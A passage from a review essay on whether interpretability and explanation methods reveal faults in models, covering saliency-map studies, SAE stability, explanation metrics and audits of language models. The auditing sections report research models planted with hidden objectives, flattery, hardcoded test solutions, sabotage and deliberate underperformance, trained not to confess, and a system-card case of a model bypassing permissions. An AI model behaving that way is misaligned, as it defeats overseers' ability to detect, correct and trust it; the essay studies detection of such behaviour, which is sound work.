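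The methods did worse on other bugs. When 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the right label (similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, where identical maps score 1). A developer couldn't have used the maps to find the bad labels. Maps also looked normal when a network received a kind of picture it had never been trained on, although their rankings of individual pixels were mostly unrelated to those from a network suited to such pictures.

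Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected the models trained on wrong labels or given damaged weights, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway. All participants saw maps, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without them.

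### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Developers may have more trouble recognizing a false cue they have never thought of than an obvious one, such as a patch of sky behind a bird. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as healthy if no cue moved more than 10%.

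A developer who already suspects the tag can ask for an explanation of a picture that contains one. The maps of faulty networks did highlight the tag, but so did the maps of healthy networks. With the plain gradient, the faulty hand X-ray network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to a map showing only the tag, compared with 0.56 for the healthy network's maps. For dogs, the healthy network's maps scored higher than the faulty network's (0.76 against 0.71), so a developer relying on them could have concluded that the healthy network was the faulty one. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

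A developer who suspects nothing may only look at X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for such X-rays and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert her. Their scores are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But separately trained networks can have different maps for many reasons, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues, and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be effective. Even then, a person would have to recognise a measurable difference as the sign of a fault.

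The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some were told about possible misleading cues and others weren't. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. A third saw the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. These are the median answers to whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

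| Explanation | Healthy model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had been told about the cues and given TCAV. Among those who hadn't been told, the explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. A developer with that much doubt might investigate further or release the model.

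TCAV's success depended on someone supplying the right concept, so it only confirmed a suspicion. Explanations can sometimes reveal faults that nobody suspected. LIME showed that the religion classifier relied on the word "Posting", but that word was common and obviously irrelevant. Reliance on a blur or a rare tag is harder to notice, because no word identifies the blur and the tag may not appear in any picture the developer checks.

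### Auditing a language model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, earning high scores from the program that grades a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that teams identified it by inspecting active sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents, one of several techniques used in the investigation.

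That is a real discovery, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then tested and confirmed.

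Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the auditing game. Developers can usually search their own training data but outside auditors often can't, so the tools may be more useful to auditors. The agents' success rates may be inflated, because the researchers used this game both to develop the agents and to test them.

### AuditBench

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools across many faults. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected results. They instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

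The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Every combination of tool and model had 16 runs. These are some of the results:

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
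| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods need no access to the model's internals and work partly by making the model reproduce its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. When a helper had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

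Five tools used the model's activations, and how much they helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Without the honesty tool, the other four averaged about 51%. But continuing raw text with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. On models that learned from conversations, the five tools made almost no difference on average. On all models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

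Activation oracles were among the better internal tools, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs helped little overall, but they helped a lot in one case. With chat alone, the agent discovered in 1 of 16 runs that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 runs when it used SAE latents about regulation and criticism of government to guide its questions, but two of the methods with a helper succeeded in 15.

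### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. For the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE returned latents about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the solutions worked only on the expected tests.

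At other times the agent barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the agent never tried it, which is why a helper that ran it automatically made such a difference. Some tools also distracted the agent. The honesty tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, might have made better use of the evidence. But in the prediction test by Karvonen and colleagues, which was not an open-ended audit, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs, even after another model spent a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool.

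Questioning models isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

### Uses on real models

Anthropic uses these tools on models it intends to release, so in some cases nobody planted the fault. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. An NLA led researchers to the cause, which was training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in their original language. In another, a calculator returned a wrong answer, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA indicated that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem.

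A developer can act on the first finding by repairing the data, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that she needed the NLA to reach it. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For the Russian answer, Claude Opus 4.1 gave the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For the calculator case, the right cause was the first guess every time.

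This is good evidence that the causes were not hard to think of. It's weaker evidence that the tool was useless, because a developer with three guesses still has to find out which one is right. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included helpful details.

Anthropic also uses the tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. For example, researchers have used them to argue that a model regarded its own bypass of permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions if it had considered this illegitimate, and that the tools provide limited evidence for such causal claims. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. Without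 that comparison, readers can't tell from these cases whether the explanations the developer consulted changed any decision about the model.

Anthropic has also tested its audits as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. Those three models weren't trained to hide the sabotage, so a hidden fault would be a harder test.

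### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers have to plant faults because they rarely know what is wrong with a real model. But briefly training a model on one odd behaviour may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. If a model was trained to hide a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model starts its reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the tools did well in earlier audits but failed on natural behaviour. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names that misled Gemma, so a tool that reports it only repeats what the auditor can already read.

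Szablewski and colleagues tested directly whether the method of planting matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they recorded how often an activation oracle helped an investigator name the quirk from unrelated prompts:

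| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk named |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk blended into the model's normal later training | 10.8% |
| Imitating the outputs of another model that had the quirk | 16.3% |

The second row is probably closest to how a natural fault arises, and its result is among the lowest. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from even earlier stages of training to be harder to find. Adding unrelated data to the quirk's training data, which earlier researchers had recommended to make the test more realistic, had no consistent effect. The oracle also had an advantage in these tests because it could compare the model with a version from before the quirk, which an auditor of a real model often doesn't have.

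More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a fault in a model can damage the rest of it. In one published set, models given a hidden rule for decisions such as buying a car wrote noticeably worse chat responses than the original model, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from its reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates activations into the words they favour, tended to become more useful for finding the rule in models that regained more of their general ability.

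The same pattern appeared in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirks of models that did better on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Training that plants a fault can therefore make a tool fail by damaging the model, just as it can make a tool succeed by leaving an obvious trace. These are correlations among small models, and the finding covers only one of the nine tools tested on the car-buying models.

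Natural faults avoid both problems, and Karvonen and colleagues investigate each fault by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, for about $1–2. A developer puzzled by a mistake like Gemma's could do the same, and would learn its cause more reliably than from any of the three tools. This doesn't work when no edit isolates the suspected cause. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it recognised a test, but removing every sign of the test could change much else about the prompt. Developers most want to look inside the model in such cases, but they also have no known answer to check the tool's output against.

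## Where findings fail to carry over to other models, data and users

A developer who can't check an explanation against a known answer must rely on tests that other people ran with other models, data and users, and the results don't always carry over. Guided Backpropagation fails a randomization test on ordinary photographs but passes one on joined photographs, and hint tests become uninformative on models that no longer follow hints. The problem may be the explanation method, the score or the study design, and a better method won't help if the score was misleading.

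### New data for the same concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes an SAE latent for Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English texts almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a text with the phrase scores higher than one without it, was 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. They also translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English version than on any translation, and it didn't activate on the French one.

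The latent may still be faithful to Gemma, which could represent the English phrase separately. But the label, "mentions of living rooms", is too broad, and a labelling test that included translations would have shown this.

This was one of eight tests in which the researchers changed the data, for example by altering the spelling of names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers built on SAE latents often did worse than ordinary linear probes. They may have relied on irrelevant latents, so the researchers had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On the living-room task, this raised the AUC by only 0.024, so most of the loss came from relevant latents that didn't work on the new data.

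*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested a more abstract concept, whether a question is answerable. The researchers chose latents for the model Gemma 2 using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard dataset of passages and questions. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%.

Results on four other datasets were uneven. The probe and several latents did well on equations, where an unanswerable question contains a variable with no value. A few latents matched the probe on another set of passages and questions. Some also did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents failed on yes-or-no questions.

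Better latents existed for some of these datasets, but selecting the best performers on SQuAD missed them. Heindrich and colleagues therefore blame the search as well as the SAEs. Selecting latents on several datasets and testing them on another would reveal this problem earlier, but with 131,000 latents to choose from, some could still match by chance.

A positive result can also fail to carry over because the original study used too few datasets or a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE latents did slightly better than ordinary ones, but they used a single dataset. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* made the comparison on more datasets. SAE classifiers that read only the last word's activations did better on 2.2% of them, and those that could use every word, as in Bricken's study, did better on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% once the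 ordinary classifiers also had a good way to use every word.

### Scores that change with the dataset

Researchers who rank attribution methods usually hope the ranking will hold for other people's data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, the removal method from the lender's example, on 32 datasets and three kinds of model. It sorted the results into 20 groups by model accuracy and by whether all three models had got the cases right or wrong.

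The first faithfulness score is the correlation between each feature's attribution and the change in output when an average value replaces that feature. SHAP scored higher than LIME in 19 of the 20 groups. In the last group, which contained the most accurate models and the cases that every model got wrong, LIME scored 0.50 and SHAP 0.21. LIME's score for individual models ranged from −0.64 to 0.98, so its average is a poor guide to how it will do on a new dataset.

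Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 on the first score, but this proves little, because its attributions are almost the same changes in output that the score measures. On a second score, calculated by removing features one after another, the three methods' averages were within about 0.04 of each other in every group. Feature ablation's large lead therefore comes from a flaw in the first score. Comparing the methods on a score that none of them computes directly would have revealed this flaw.

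Pereira and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's accuracy and the scores of its explanations, and explanations of the more accurate models tended to be less stable. They suspect that the complexity of the dataset matters more than accuracy. The number of features had a correlation of 0.71 with how widely an explanation spread credit among them. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because its highest possible value is the natural logarithm of the number of features. That maximum is 1.4 for the smallest dataset (4 features) and 7.5 for the largest (1,776).

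The study's design may also have made explanations for datasets with many features look worse than they were. LIME and SHAP each used 200 altered inputs regardless of the number of features, which is too few to estimate 1,776 numbers reliably. Adding inputs until the explanations stopped changing could have shown whether the problem was too few samples or the methods themselves.

Results can also differ between kinds of model. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a fidelity score after removing each explanation's top three features. For a neural network, the score was 0.98 with LIME and 0.84 with SHAP. For XGBoost, it was 0.62 with either method, whether the researchers removed three features or 82. A score that barely changes with the number of features removed can't show which ones matter, so the XGBoost result isn't evidence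 that LIME and SHAP are equally good. Running the same test with a random ranking would have made this obvious.

### Models that predict equally well

Statisticians call a group of models with nearly the same performance a Rashomon set. Thackshanaramana B found that SHAP rankings often differ between models that make the same predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights often assign an image to the same class while their attribution maps highlight markedly different pixels.

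The attribution methods may not be at fault. Guide Labs points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from the set, so it shouldn't be treated as the only possible reason for the decision. A lender could test how much this matters by retraining its model ten times and counting how often an applicant's most important feature changes.

Some scores for explanations don't reflect differences between models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two linear models with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). Six common scores compare an explanation with the model's weights, but use only the order or signs of the weights. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for both models, even though the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

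Their alternative, AXE, looks for other cases in the data that have similar values for the features an explanation ranks highest. If the model usually gives those cases the same answer as the case being explained, the explanation scores well. Because AXE uses only real cases, a company can't fool it with a model that gives harmless-looking answers on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues report that it detected this kind of deception every time.

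But AXE can't distinguish models that make the same predictions on the data. Suppose two features are always equal and a model uses only the first. An explanation that credits only the second would score as well as one that credits only the first, because both pick out the same similar cases. Telling the two explanations apart requires an input where the features differ, the kind of artificial input that AXE avoids.

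### Dictionaries from different random starts

SAEs have the same problem even when the language model stays fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They then matched the latents in each pair one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the weights that activate each latent and once using its direction in the dictionary. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

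SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the others.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other SAE had a vague label that predicted poorly. An auditor who finds no latent for deception therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept, because an SAE trained from a different random start might have one.

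The design of an SAE affects how much its features vary across random starts. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity than between TopK SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across random starts when 64 could be active at once, but almost none were stable when 256 could be active.

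Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can score similarly on standard metrics yet learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on five million tokens came close to the reference at reconstructing activations and detecting concepts, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The problem lies in both the method and the metrics, because SAE training has many nearly equally good solutions and reconstruction scores can't distinguish between them.

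Training a second SAE from a different random start is the obvious check, and without it a result can falsely appear to be a success. Paulo and Belrose describe a study by Balagansky and colleagues that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. The DeepMind team that made those SAEs told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same random numbers, which probably explains some of the agreement. Researchers who can't train a second SAE may be able to estimate the risk from the first. *Neighbor Crowding* reports that six statistics from a single training run predicted, with an AUC of 0.87, which latents would be stable.

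Some findings do hold when training begins from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

The study tested this idea with 100 artificial features. Eighty had distinct directions, and SAEs trained from different starting points recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 shared a plane, and each reappeared in another SAE only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs tended to recover the same plane. An auditor could therefore put more trust in a finding about a group of latents than in one about a single unstable latent.

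*PhysSAE* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for networks that solve physics equations. The latents of SAEs trained from different starting points had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but by the study's measure, causal effects stayed about as localised when the researchers retrained the networks.

### Simplified tasks and stated preferences

Experiments with people often use a simplified task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such experiments predict what happens when people make the real decision. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

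In one experiment, a simulatability test, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content of meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
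| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this format | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: people who preferred this format | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference in performance, so a designer who relied on it would have missed that the ingredient lists led to more overreliance. If the designer had instead asked people making the real decision which format they preferred, the designer would have chosen the worse one for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

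They think the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. A small follow-up fits this account: when 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The two main experiments also differed in that participants saw the true fat content only when predicting the AI's answer.

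Explanations raised overall accuracy on the real decisions from 68% with the AI's answer alone to 74%. This gain is larger than the near-zero average in the meta-analyses, but the group without explanations had only 19 people, and participants could have scored 75% by copying every AI answer. The study is good evidence against choosing an explanation by a proxy task (a flaw of study design) or by preference (a flaw of metric). Measuring the real decision, with separate results for right and wrong advice, avoids both flaws.

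### Well-rated text and a judge that isn't a person

Ratings of written explanations can similarly mislead. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to turn SHAP values into short texts about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Texts produced the same way had earned high ratings for plausibility and clarity in an earlier study. The new study tested whether the texts helped a judge with five tasks, using the same two language models as judges instead of people.

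| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a control for irrelevant text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

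None of the first four differences was statistically significant. In the second task, judges answered 45.8% of questions correctly when given a text about a different week, about the same as with the right text, and their confidence didn't differ significantly. But the results are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. In the fourth task, the true effect on the odds of a correct answer could range from a 25% reduction to more than a fourfold increase.

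The fifth result is clearer. The text made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which raised their accuracy on normal data from 95.0% to 98.3% but halved their ability to recognise corrupted data. A test on normal data alone would have shown only the improvement.

The study used language models as judges, so it provides limited evidence of whether the texts are useful to people. The judges also saw the SHAP values, so the text repeated information they could already read. A person who can't interpret a table of SHAP values might gain more from the text, or might find it even more persuasive. The experiment does expose a flaw in the metric, since good ratings are not enough to show that a text is useful. But only a trial with real users could show whether the texts help them.

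### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model because they want to learn about whatever it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step can fail even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful:

1. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with real outcomes.
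2. A faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model.
3. Neither test compares how the model works with how the world works, so passing both can't show that the two work alike.

In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that identify the left or right side of the body. The maps were faithful in this respect, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers have nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so a difference between the sources could help predict the diagnosis.

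Testing the networks on images from new hospitals was enough to reveal the fault, as they lost about half their performance there. The example shows that a faithful explanation can mislead a scientist about a disease. It doesn't test the stronger claim about a perfectly reliable model, because these networks weren't reliable at new hospitals.

Patient positioning during the X-ray is a harder case, because part of it had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If that were true everywhere, a network that used positioning would pass every test on ordinary patients. A sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would show whether the network relied on positioning, but such patients would never appear in the data. Researchers would have to find a ward that positions everyone the same way or alter the images, and both options require knowledge about patients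 that neither the model nor its explanation can provide.

Even a model that gives the right output for every possible input may reach it by a different process from the one that produces the outcome in the world. For example, one calculator might compute 17 × 6 by multiplying and another by adding 17 six times. They always give the same answer, but an accurate description of one calculator's steps would be false of the other.

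This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms but weaker for claims about what would happen if something changed, which Oh and Jin also include. If a model correctly predicted the result of every possible experiment, a faithful account of how its predictions change would also be true of the world. Real models seldom meet that condition, because their data mostly come from observing patients rather than experimenting on them.

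Oh and Jin argue that when scientists build known causes into a model to make its structure match the world's, those causes are an assumption they brought to the model, not something they learned from its explanation. The assumption also covers only the steps the scientists specified, and the model may carry out each of those steps differently from how it happens in the world.

A better attribution method or faithfulness score wouldn't prevent this failure, because the mistake is in the inference. Researchers made the same mistake when they gave medical reasons for the reversed chest-pain codes. Checking the result against what cardiologists already knew would have revealed the error.

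Oh and Jin still think that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth testing. The X-ray study used its heat maps well in this way. They highlighted the markers, and the researchers then swapped the markers to test whether the model relied on them.
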